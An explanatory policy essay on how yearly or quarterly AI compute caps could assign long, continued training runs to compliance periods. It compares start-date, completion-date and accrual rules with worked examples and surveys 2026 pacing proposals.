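# Assigning long and continued AI training runs to compliance periods under compute caps

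## Why a long training run is hard to fit into a yearly compute limit

A compute cap limits the amount of computation that a developer may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government, or a group of companies acting by agreement, could set one permanent limit or a new allowance for each compliance period, such as a year or a quarter. Training a large model takes months, so a run may start in one year and end in the next. Periodic allowances, unlike a permanent limit, therefore need a rule for deciding which year's allowance the run counts against.

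A hypothetical training run, called the example run here, begins on 1 October of year 1 and ends on 31 March of year 2. It uses 1.2×10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for counting training computation) at an even rate. The developer trains nothing else, and its allowance is 1.0×10^27 FLOP for year 1 and 2.0×10^27 for year 2. The run needs only two-fifths of the combined allowance of 3.0×10^27 FLOP, but whether it is legal still depends on the attribution rule, which a regulator uses to assign computation to compliance periods.

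| Attribution rule | Charge to year 1 (×10^27 FLOP) | Charge to year 2 (×10^27 FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-date: the whole run counts in the year it begins | 1.2 | 0 | Over the year 1 allowance by 0.2 |
| Completion-date: the whole run counts in the year it ends | 0 | 1.2 | Legal, with 0.8 left in year 2 |
| Accrual: each year pays for what the developer spent in it | 0.6 | 0.6 | Legal, with 0.4 left in year 1 and 1.4 in year 2 |

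(The even split in the last row is a rounding. The run has 92 days in year 1 and 90 in year 2, so the exact charges are 0.607 and 0.593.)

Both rules give odd results. Under the start-date rule, the developer has used 0.6×10^27 FLOP by New Year's Eve, well under its limit, but is in breach because the regulator has charged it for computation that has not happened yet. Under the completion-date rule, the regulator counts no training in year 1, even though a very large computer did nothing but train for three months of that year.

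### What happens during a run

A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps performed per second. To perform 1.2×10^27 FLOP in 182 days, the developer's computer must sustain about 7.6×10^19 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. If the run achieves 40% of that peak, it needs about 190,000 H100s for half a year.

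There are two common ways to calculate a training run's total compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the hardware-based and parameter-based approaches. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their rate of use and the time they ran. The second calculates the total from the model's design and the amount of data it processed. Because the hardware-based calculation includes time, anyone who has its figures can split the total at midnight on 31 December. The parameter-based calculation doesn't include dates, so splitting its total requires a separate record of how far training had progressed by then.

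Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It begins with pretraining, in which the model tries to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training software shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Post-training is everything that follows, including fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

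In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives an account of training that he calls simplified but informative. Roughly, the developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses other techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities. He adds that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the phases. Erben and colleagues put more weight on this blurring. They point to reinforcement-style methods that spend much of their computation running the model rather than updating it, to training data generated by other models, and to companies that update their models so often that a new model is hard to tell from a modified old one.

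Pretraining has a fairly definite first and last day, but post-training may begin the next morning or several months later, and it may continue after the developer has released the model to customers. A regulator who assigns a run's compute to the period in which the run is completed must therefore first define completion. The example avoids this problem by treating the whole 1.2×10^27 FLOP as one continuous job, but real training runs will not always be continuous.

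Checkpoints make a long run even harder to fit into a yearly limit. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, and developers save many of them during a run, partly so that a hardware failure sets them back hours rather than weeks. Checkpoints can be kept indefinitely, so a developer can load one a year later and resume training, a practice known as continued training. The computation that went into the saved weights is the new run's inherited compute. None of it is performed in the new period, and whether a regulator should count it anyway is a question that doesn't arise with an ordinary annual budget.

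### Thresholds, allowances and ceilings

Most existing law on training compute sets thresholds rather than caps. A developer that passes a threshold takes on duties but may go on training. The clearest case is the EU AI Act, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The example run would pass the EU threshold after about 36 hours, and the provider's duties would then be the same whichever year the rest of the run fell in.

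A threshold of this kind sorts models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study, recommends it as an initial filter but acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise presents thresholds as a way to identify potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. An error in a filter creates some extra paperwork for the developer or lets a model avoid some scrutiny. An error in a cap stops a training run or allows one that the cap should have stopped, so the date on which a run counts matters much more under a cap.

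Caps themselves come in two forms, and an attribution rule does a different job in each.

An allowance limits a flow. It covers everything a developer spends on training within one period, across all of its runs. In symbols, for each period p the regulator requires

Σ q(i, p) ≤ A(p),

where A(p) is the allowance and q(i, p) is the part of run i's computation that the regulator charges to period p. The start-date, completion-date and accrual rules are three ways of filling in q. Whichever one applies, the charges for a run add up to the whole of its computation, so the rule decides only which account the regulator debits. If the developer in the example also wants to do a smaller run of 0.5×10^27 FLOP inside year 1, the choice reaches that run too. Under accrual the example run has left only 0.4 in the account and the smaller run must shrink or wait. Under the completion-date rule the year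 1 account is untouched and the smaller run fits easily.

A per-model ceiling limits a stock, the computation built up in the weights of one model. The test is

K(m) ≤ L(p),

where K(m) is all the compute behind model m, inherited compute included if the law counts it, and L(p) is the ceiling in period p. There is no account here and nothing to debit. A developer under a ceiling of 2.0×10^27 may train as many models of that size as it has chips for. What attribution does is pick the p, that is, the year whose ceiling applies to the model. If the ceiling never changes, the choice makes no difference and the calendar drops out altogether. It comes back as soon as the ceiling rises from year to year, as it might if lawmakers expected safety methods to improve.

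Suppose the figures in the example were per-model ceilings of 1.0×10^27 and 2.0×10^27. The run would be too big if judged by its start date but not if judged by its completion date. Accrual has no exact counterpart, because comparing each year's 0.6 with that year's ceiling would make no sense when the finished model embodies all 1.2. The nearest equivalent is a running test, in which the model's total so far must always stay under the ceiling then in force. The example run passes this test, with a total of 0.6 at New Year and 1.2 at the end. Had the developer begun on 1 July at the same speed, the run would have reached 1.0 at the end of November and would have had to stop for a month until the higher ceiling took effect.

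Flow and stock differ most when training continues from a checkpoint. Suppose the same developer uses 0.9×10^27 FLOP to train a model in year 1, saves it, and uses another 1.5×10^27 to continue training it in year 2. Each year's use is within that year's allowance under any of the three rules. The model has now been trained with 2.4×10^27 FLOP, more than a year 2 ceiling of 2.0×10^27 would permit. A regulator who cares about the capability of the single strongest model should not expect an allowance to prevent this kind of accumulation. A ceiling does prevent it if the law counts the compute the model inherited, but it does not limit the developer's total compute use.

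The choice between an allowance and a ceiling depends partly on whether a regulator means to supervise companies or models. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would base regulation of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) on characteristics of the developing organisation and give less weight to rules for particular models or uses. The proposal is about regulation in general, not caps, but an allowance fits its approach better than a ceiling does because an allowance applies to the developer and a ceiling applies to the model.

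### How often a run crosses a boundary

The length of frontier training runs is not well documented, because the largest developers treat the schedule and size of their runs as commercial secrets. Erben and colleagues remark that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was the only company building reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage but gives no figure.

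If training runs of a given length start at random points in the calendar, the share that crosses a boundary between compliance periods is the run length divided by the period length, up to 100%.

| Assumed length of run | Share crossing a year-end | Share crossing a quarter-end |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 17% | 67% |
| Three months | 25% | Practically all |
| Six months | 50% | Practically all, most of them twice |

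Large training runs often cross from one yearly period into the next, and they usually cross a boundary if the periods are quarterly. A legislator who prefers quarters for tighter control can expect the rule for assigning a run's compute to periods to apply to nearly every large run.

But developers can change both the length and the start date of a run. The developer in the example could use twice as many chips and finish by the end of December, which would break the year 1 allowance under all three attribution rules. It could also delay the start. Diario TI reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was unrelated to any cap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted it, and UA.News adds that the company would extend it if progress on security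 by January fell short. Under a yearly cap with a start-date rule, the same delay would have moved the entire run from the 2026 allowance to the 2027 one.

A delay like that may also do little to slow a developer's progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a model to estimate that six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Even if the true figure were several times larger, a developer that could gain a much bigger allowance by waiting until January would have good reason to wait.

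### What limits exist in late 2026

No government appears to have a compute cap with yearly or quarterly allowances in force. Existing laws instead set thresholds for individual models. Many proposals would go further, and they are changing quickly. Most of them are described as "pacing", which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay when AI of a given capability arrives. The term spread after an open letter in the summer of 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies, by Fist and Khan's count in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, asked their government to help build the tools for pacing. There is less agreement on what the term means, and the policy writer Anton Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing is or how anyone would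 carry it out.

Some proposals limit how capable a model may be. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He did not name a first limit or a date for one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

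Pachocki himself lists several defects in the metric, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. For example, training a model to reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive per-token comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call a perplexity limit good but less good than the alternatives, partly because developers could game it.

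A perplexity limit, like a per-model ceiling, avoids the question of which year a run's compute counts toward, because perplexity is a property of the finished weights and doesn't depend on when the developer did the work. The limit would also change when the industry reached a milestone, not on 1 January. A run could still be under way when the limit changed, so the drafters would have to say which limit applied, but the problem would arise once per milestone instead of every year.

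Amodei took a similar line eight days later in an essay on his own site, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for legislation, the last of which is pacing the frontier. To do this, Diario TI reports, he would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he gives no values. He also wants a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger new model to build the next one. Lifland quotes Amodei's wording on blocking models and disagrees with him, since the AI Futures Project favours caps on the compute that goes into AI research. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own call for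 flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, as UA.News reports. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Other proposals do limit compute, but as a share of a company's total. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, among its options, that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to monitor such limits. Each company would log when its workloads ran and how many GPU-hours they used (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), classify each workload as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals,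 perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) use a 15% cap on capabilities research as an illustration. They roughly estimate that, from January 2027, it would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does AI research. They think even that would most likely not be enough.

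A share is a flow limit, so it resembles the yearly allowance more than anything in Pachocki's or Amodei's proposals does. Unlike the allowance, it is not a fixed amount of FLOP, because a company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles the compute that 15% provides. At the speed assumed above, the example run would need about 190,000 chips. A company under a 15% cap could assign that many only if it owned about 1.27 million and did no other capabilities work. A company with fewer chips could still do the run, but more slowly.

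Dean and Larsen's fortnightly report comes closest to a compliance period. If the first reporting period opened on 1 October, the 182-day example run would appear in thirteen consecutive reports, each showing the GPU-hours used in those two weeks. That amounts to accrual, although they present the report as a way to disclose compute, not to solve the problem of long runs.

Some writers, mostly those who want to rule out superintelligence, have also proposed fixed caps on total training compute. A fixed cap on a single model needs no compliance period. No published proposal seems to combine the two ideas by granting each developer a set quantity of FLOP per year or quarter, and none seems to include a rule for assigning a run that spans two periods. An unpublished draft bill or a private agreement between companies might do either.

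## Charging the whole run to the period in which it begins

Under a start-date rule, the regulator needs to know a run's size before it starts. The developer therefore declares the run in advance with an estimate of its compute, and the regulator deducts the whole estimate from the developer's allowance for the period in which the run starts.

### From declaration to debit

The declaration must contain enough detail for the regulator to check the estimate. In the Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues list the information a developer should have ready shortly before a large run, including the chips allocated to each phase of training, the efficiency expected from smaller test runs, the method behind the compute estimate, the shortest and longest planned durations, and a timetable with milestones. They wrote the list for notices under the EU AI Act, but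 a regulator enforcing a cap would need much the same information.

The estimate for the example run is 1.2×10^27 FLOP, which is 0.2×10^27 more than the year 1 allowance, so the regulator refuses the run. If the developer shrank the run by a sixth, it would finish around 1 March and use all of the year 1 allowance. The developer could also wait until 1 January, when the full run would fit into the year 2 allowance with 0.8×10^27 FLOP to spare.

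The law also has to deal with runs that use more compute than estimated. Suppose the developer takes the smaller run and the regulator approves it at 1.0×10^27. In January the engineers notice that the chips are running at 44% of their peak, not the planned 40%. If they train for all 152 planned days, the total will reach 1.1×10^27, and the year 1 account is already closed and empty. The regulator could charge the extra 0.1×10^27 to year 2, but then developers would have a reason to declare too little and have the rest charged later. A stricter rule would treat the declared figure as a hard limit, so the developer would have to stop after about 138 days. Developers would then declare more than they expect to need and lose any surplus at the end of the year. The stricter rule seems better, because the company that made a bad estimate bears the consequences.

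Erben and colleagues note that hardware-based and parameter-based calculations of training compute usually agree but can differ by up to a factor of two. A cap would have to name one method, and they prefer the hardware-based one for regulation. Rounding adds to the error. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) asks providers to report their estimates to two significant figures. At that precision, "1.2×10^27" covers everything from 1.15 to 1.25×10^27, a range whose width is ten times the compute that triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties.

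Even so, the start-date rule has the merit that the regulator decides before the developer uses the compute. A developer refused on 20 September loses a plan, whereas one refused in February would lose several months of work on a very large computer, and both it and the regulator would know this when they argued about the case. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about notices, describing the end of training as the moment of perfect accuracy but too late for preventive governance. The rule also helps an approved developer, which knows from the first day that no later change in its allowance will interrupt the run.

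### When does a run begin?

All this depends on the run's start date, which the developer largely chooses. Developers prepare for months before training a frontier model, and Erben and colleagues identify six points at which the developer learns more about how much compute the model will need. The last column of the table applies their timings to the example run.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Example run |
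|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough size of the model, most compute available | Between the previous 1 October and 1 July |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Design of the model, amount of data | 1 July to 1 September |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings tested in small runs | 20 August to 17 September |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed | 17 September to the end of the month |
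| Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | 1 October |
| Training completion | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The final total | 31 March |

The study recommends that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources, since the estimate is good by then and the main expense still lies ahead. The detailed chapter puts this point at days to two weeks before training, while the executive summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another. A difference of a few weeks would hardly matter under the EU threshold.

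Under a periodic cap, the definition of a run's start could matter a great deal. A notice date is not a start date, but a drafter might treat the commitment of resources as the start, since that is when the company makes its decision. Every run that began training in the first days of January would then count against the previous year. If the drafter chose the first day of training instead, a developer could commit its chips in December, delay training until New Year's Day and move the whole run into the new year.

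The Commission's guidelines offer a ready-made definition. They are not binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They date the lifecycle of a general-purpose model from the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and post-training may follow. Providers should estimate the model's total compute before the large run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep monitoring their actual and expected compute use in case the total later crosses the threshold.

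This would be a workable starting point for a cap, though it leaves two problems. The first is that "large" is a matter of judgement. A developer could begin with something it calls an experiment, find that it is going well, and add chips until the experiment has become the main run. It could then argue that the run started when the experiment did if it had allowance left over from the old year, or when the chips arrived if it did not.

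The other problem is deciding when a run ends. The Commission counts all later development by the same provider as part of the model's lifecycle, even after the model has gone on sale. That makes sense for risk assessment, because a company shouldn't be able to shed its duties by calling an update a new model. But a start-date rule that used this definition would count next year's reinforcement learning, and the year after's, toward the year in which pretraining began. Nobody could estimate that compute in advance. A drafter would need to choose an end point, perhaps the end of pretraining, and give later training its own start date. Developers would then have a reason to split their work into separately dated pieces.

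Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may move to continuous training, in which they update models without a clear beginning or end, and say that this leaves no single moment of commitment. For the EU threshold, they suggest that a provider should notify when it commits to a training regime that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined time. A cap could use a similar time limit. Without one, a developer that started a continuous run in year 1 could claim that all its training from then on belonged to year 1.

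The United States once came close to collecting the information that a start-date rule would need. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains. The reports would also have covered computing clusters above a certain size and companies' plans for the next six months. A large run would normally have appeared in two reports before it began, well ahead of resource commitment in the table above. The figures would have been rougher, but the regulator would have had months rather than days to respond.

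The proposed reporting rule would have required companies with nothing to report to confirm that every quarter, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The entry uses a copy from November 2024 and lists the proposal as unfinished. The proposal was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 and which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls "now-repealed". No final version of the rule seems to have followed. The proposal set no compute cap, so it didn't need to assign runs to quarters.

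### Two years' allowance in one year

Even when a run's start date is clear, the compute a regulator charges to a year can differ from the compute developers use in it. Suppose the cap is 2.0×10^27 FLOP a year, and a developer trains nothing in year 1 until 31 December, when it starts a run of 1.0×10^27 FLOP. The regulator charges the whole run to year 1, although practically all of the work happens in year 2. During year 2 the developer also starts and finishes runs totalling 2.0×10^27 FLOP, that year's full allowance. In total, it uses about 3.0×10^27 FLOP in year 2 without breaking any rule.

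To put this generally, let A be the allowance for one period and let allowances grow by a factor g, so that the next period's allowance is gA. Physical spending in the next period can reach

A + gA = (1 + 1/g) × gA,

or 1 + 1/g times that period's cap. When allowances double, g is 2 and the ratio is 1.5.

| Growth factor g from one period to the next | Highest physical use, as a multiple of the period's cap |
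|---|---|
| 0.5 (the allowance halves) | 3.0 |
| 1 (no change) | 2.0 |
| 1.19 (quarterly allowances that double over a year) | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.2 |

Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If allowances grew at the same rate, the overshoot would be limited to 20–25%. But a government that adopts a cap probably wants slower growth, which would make the overshoot larger. The overshoot is largest when the allowance shrinks. A developer that knows the limit will halve on 1 January has a strong incentive to start the largest run it can on 31 December. Compute use could therefore rise sharply in the year the regulator meant to cut it.

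The calculation assumes that the late run finishes within the following period. Most runs would do so under yearly allowances, since Erben and colleagues put the typical length at two to six months. Under quarterly allowances, runs must last three months or less to reach the full ratio. The calculation also assumes that the developer can start and finish all of the new period's runs inside that period, and that it has enough chips. At the speed assumed for the example run, using 3.0×10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 240,000 H100s, while staying at the cap takes about 160,000. The example developer's 190,000 could perform at most 2.4×10^27 FLOP in a year, or 1.2 times the cap. Few companies would buy 80,000 extra chips for a single year of additional training, but a large developer could move some of the chips that serve its customers to training.

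The overshoot gives the developer no extra compute overall. The regulator debits each run before the developer performs it, so if declared totals are hard limits, the compute used since the cap began can never exceed the allowances granted so far. The developer also can't overshoot every year, because after using both allowances in year 2 it has nothing left to push into year 3. If the aim is to limit the total amount of training, the start-date rule does this well, and bunching only delays some of the developer's training. The overshoot matters more if the aim is to limit training in any one year, perhaps because evaluators can handle only so many new models.

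Longer runs make the problem worse. If a run could last indefinitely and do most of its work near the end, a developer could save up several years' allowances and use them all in one year. If allowances grow by a constant factor g > 1 each year, the ratio of compute used in that year to the year's cap approaches 1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … = g/(g − 1) as the developer saves over more years, which is twice the cap for g = 2. If allowances never grew, the ratio would have no limit, since a developer could, for example, wait ten years and use ten allowances together. So the rule needs a maximum run duration as well as a start date.

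### What wind and solar developers did with a start-date rule

The same question has come up in American tax law. A federal tax credit for wind power used to depend on when a project entered service. In January 2013 Congress changed the test to whether construction began before 1 January 2014. The Internal Revenue Service then had to define the start of construction, and its Notice 2013-29 gave developers two ways to show that they had begun.

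Under the physical-work test, digging the foundation for a turbine or pouring its concrete pad counted, as did factory work on a custom-built transformer under a binding contract. Planning, obtaining permits and clearing the site did not count. A 2014 notice confirmed that the test depended on the nature of the work, with no minimum amount or cost. Under the alternative 5% test, a developer qualified by paying or incurring at least 5% of the project's total cost. Either way, the developer then had to keep making progress on the project. Under 2016 guidance, the tax service presumed that it had done so if the project entered service within four calendar years after the year in which construction began. Similar rules later applied to solar power's investment tax credit.

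The American Wind Energy Association, a trade body, counted more than 12 gigawatts of wind power under construction at the end of 2013. About 10.9 of those had started in the last three months of the year, while developers had completed only about 1.1 gigawatts in all of 2013. This is strong evidence that companies chose their start dates to meet the deadline. Most of the projects still seem to have been real, because the industry completed some 13 gigawatts over the next two years.

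Congress and the Trump administration tightened the rules in 2025. A law signed on 4 July required wind and solar projects to begin construction within a year or enter service by the end of 2027. Three days later, President Trump ordered the Treasury by executive order to prevent the "artificial acceleration or manipulation" of eligibility and to restrict broad safe harbours unless developers had built a substantial part of the facility. The tax service's Notice 2025-42, issued that August, did less than the order required. It removed the 5% test for projects starting from 2 September, except for small solar installations, but kept the four-year presumption and the physical-work test, which sets no minimum amount of work.

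A compute regulator would face the same choices. The physical-work test corresponds to the first training step, which a developer could perform on a few chips on 31 December while using the rest of the computer for other work. The 5% test looks better if it counts compute, since a token start would not be enough. Counting money would be a mistake, because a developer that buys chips for one run can use them for any other. In the example run, 5% is 0.06×10^27 FLOP, or about nine days at full speed, so a developer would have to start by about 22 December for the run to count in that year.

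But a small minimum does little to reduce bunching. If a share s of the run must take place before the boundary, physical use in the next period can reach 1 + (1 − s)/g times the cap. For g = 2, a 5% minimum lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.475, and a 50% minimum lowers it only to 1.25. A high minimum also weakens the main reason for choosing the start-date rule, which was to decide early, because the regulator would have to wait weeks or months to learn which year to charge.

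The continuity requirement seems more useful to borrow. Four years is far too long for training runs, but a regulator could require a run to finish within, say, six months of its declared start and to keep to something like its declared speed. This would stop developers from saving up allowances over several years and would deal with continuous training, though it would create some awkward cases when chips fail or engineers pause to fix a problem. It would not stop a developer from starting a genuine run on 31 December. The start date is also harder to prove for training than for building, because an inspector can see a concrete foundation, while the first day of training is documented mainly in the developer's own records.

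### Anthropic's move from November to January

Anthropic's recent delay shows how easily the start of a run can cross a year boundary even when there is no cap to avoid. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation from his essay. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it mainly wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, adds that the company's smaller research and development work continues during the delay.

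Six weeks before 1 January is 20 November, so a delay not much longer than the stated minimum would be enough to carry a late-November start into 2027. If a run as long as the example run had begun on 20 November and used compute at an even pace, 42 of its 182 days, and so 23% of its compute, would have fallen in 2026. Delaying it would have moved the charge for all of its compute to 2027. Developers therefore have the most reason to wait when a run is planned for the last weeks of the year. However, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer might not wait for a slightly larger allowance.

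The case also shows how little outsiders can tell about when a run starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be turning to post-training, as part of its normal cycle. Nothing in the published account rules this out, though another commenter thought a false statement this public would be very risky. Under the Commission's definition, the smaller research that continues through December would not start the new model's lifecycle, and the run would belong to 2027. But if Anthropic follows the timetable that Erben and colleagues describe, it will commit the chips in the second half of December for a start in early January, and a cap that dated runs from that commitment would charge the whole run to 2026.

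The question will arise even if nobody adopts a cap. Mynavi News reports that the same essay's principles for legislation include requiring companies to do a risk assessment when they begin training a new frontier model. A law of that kind would have to define when training begins.

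## Charging the whole run to the period in which it ends

Under a completion-date rule, the regulator waits until a run is over, asks for its total compute and deducts all of it from the allowance for the period in which the run ended. The regulator doesn't need to know when training began. The example run ends on 31 March of year 2, so all of its compute comes out of the year 2 allowance, which leaves 0.8×10^27 FLOP for the remaining nine months.

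The rule is attractive because nobody has to forecast a run's compute. The European Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, partly because providers may have to produce it before training is complete. For the example run, 30% is 0.36×10^27, so a developer could honestly declare 1.2×10^27 and finish with a total anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56×10^27. At the low end the run would fit into the year 1 allowance, and at the high end it would exceed it by more than half. A regulator using the start-date rule has to approve or refuse the run based on that estimate, whereas the completion-date rule lets the regulator ignore it and gives the developer no reason to overstate or understate it.

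### Borrowing next year's allowance

While a run is unfinished, its compute appears in no account. A developer can exploit this by using all of this year's allowance on runs that end this year and, alongside them, training a large run that it finishes a day or two after New Year. The regulator charges the large run to next year, although the developer did nearly all of the work in this one. With A for this period's allowance and gA for the next period's, as before, physical use in this period can reach

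A + gA = (1 + g) × A,

or 1 + g times the cap. Under the start-date rule the ratio was 1 + 1/g, so the two rules react to growth in opposite ways.

| Growth factor g from one period to the next | Highest use under the completion-date rule, as a multiple of the period's cap | Highest use under the start-date rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the allowance halves) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 (no change) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
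| 1.19 (quarterly allowances that double over a year) | 2.19 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

Under the start-date rule, a developer carries an old allowance into a year whose cap is usually larger, so the extra compute is modest by comparison. The completion-date rule instead lets it borrow a large future allowance in a year with a small cap. If allowances followed the four- to five-fold annual growth of recent years, a developer could use five or six times the cap in a single year. The completion-date rule does better than the start-date rule only when allowances shrink, because there is less to borrow.

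An end-date rule also lets a developer use its allowance early. A start-date rule with hard limits keeps total use within the allowances granted so far, but under an end-date rule a developer can exceed them by a full year's allowance. Completed-contract accounting similarly lets a builder work for years before paying tax on the profit. A cap meant to slow development loses much of its effect if developers can use each allowance before the year it belongs to.

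A developer can use this trick every year. If it always borrows one year ahead, it uses (1 + g) × A in the first year. In every later year it uses the following year's allowance, which is g times that year's cap.

A developer's chips limit how far this can go. The example developer's chips can perform about 2.4×10^27 FLOP in a year. Suppose it trains a 1.0×10^27 FLOP run from 1 January to 1 June of year 1, then immediately begins a 2.0×10^27 FLOP run that ends on 31 March of year 2. By the end of year 1, it has used 2.4 times that year's cap without breaking the rule or leaving any chips idle. If the year 3 allowance is 4.0×10^27 FLOP, it can start a third run on 1 April of year 2, finish it in January of year 3 and continue in the same way, so the cap never constrains it.

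The second of those runs lasts ten months, longer than the usual two to six, and a drafter would need to forbid runs that long. Otherwise a developer could complete all but the last hour of a run, pause it, and finish in whichever later year had room. Borrowing from the next two years at once raises the ratio to 1 + g + g², or seven when allowances double each year. If allowances never shrink, the ratio grows without limit as the developer borrows from more years. Quarterly allowances make borrowing easier, because a six-month run can end two quarters after it starts. With g = 1.19 per quarter, the developer could use about 3.6 times the cap.

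Overruns are the other weakness. Suppose the ten-month run comes to 2.2×10^27 because the model was still improving and the engineers kept going. The regulator finds out in April. It can fine the company, deduct the extra 0.2×10^27 from its year 3 allowance, or keep the model off the market, but it can't undo the training. The Commission has comparable powers under the AI Act, including recalls and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company might decide that a 3% fine is worth paying if the extra compute produces the best model on the market.

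Honest developers also face the risk that the allowance will be cut during a run. The example developer starts in October, assuming that the year 2 allowance will be 2.0×10^27. If the government cut it to 1.0×10^27 in December, the run would be in breach with half of its compute already used. Erben and colleagues worry about such surprises even for thresholds, and suggest that regulators publish projected ranges in advance so that companies can plan over a full training cycle. Projections would not be enough for a completion-date cap, because the government would have to fix each allowance before the longest permitted run charged to it could begin.

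### Four possible end dates

All of this assumes everyone knows when a run has ended. To see how much depends on the answer, suppose the example run instead starts on 1 August of year 1 and post-training takes the last fifth of its compute, roughly the share Erben and colleagues give for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The company's engineers begin using an early version on 10 January, and customers get the model on 1 March.

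| Event that ends the run | Date | Year charged | How the developer could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last pretraining step | 24 December | Year 1, over the allowance by 0.2×10^27 | Continue pretraining on a few chips for another week |
| End of reinforcement learning | 29 January | Year 2 | Add or drop a final round |
| First internal use | 10 January | Year 2 | Call early use "testing" |
| Release | 1 March | Year 2 | Keep the model in-house |

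The last pretraining step is the most definite of the four possible end points, since the training software logs every step. But in this case a fifth of the compute would come after it, and that share would rise if post-training keeps growing. A drafter could charge only the 0.96×10^27 of pretraining to year 1, where it would fit under the cap, and write a separate rule for the remaining 0.24×10^27. Using the end of reinforcement learning would count nearly all the compute, but that point is less definite because a company can stop, test the model for a month and start again. The Commission's notion of a lifecycle doesn't set an end date either.

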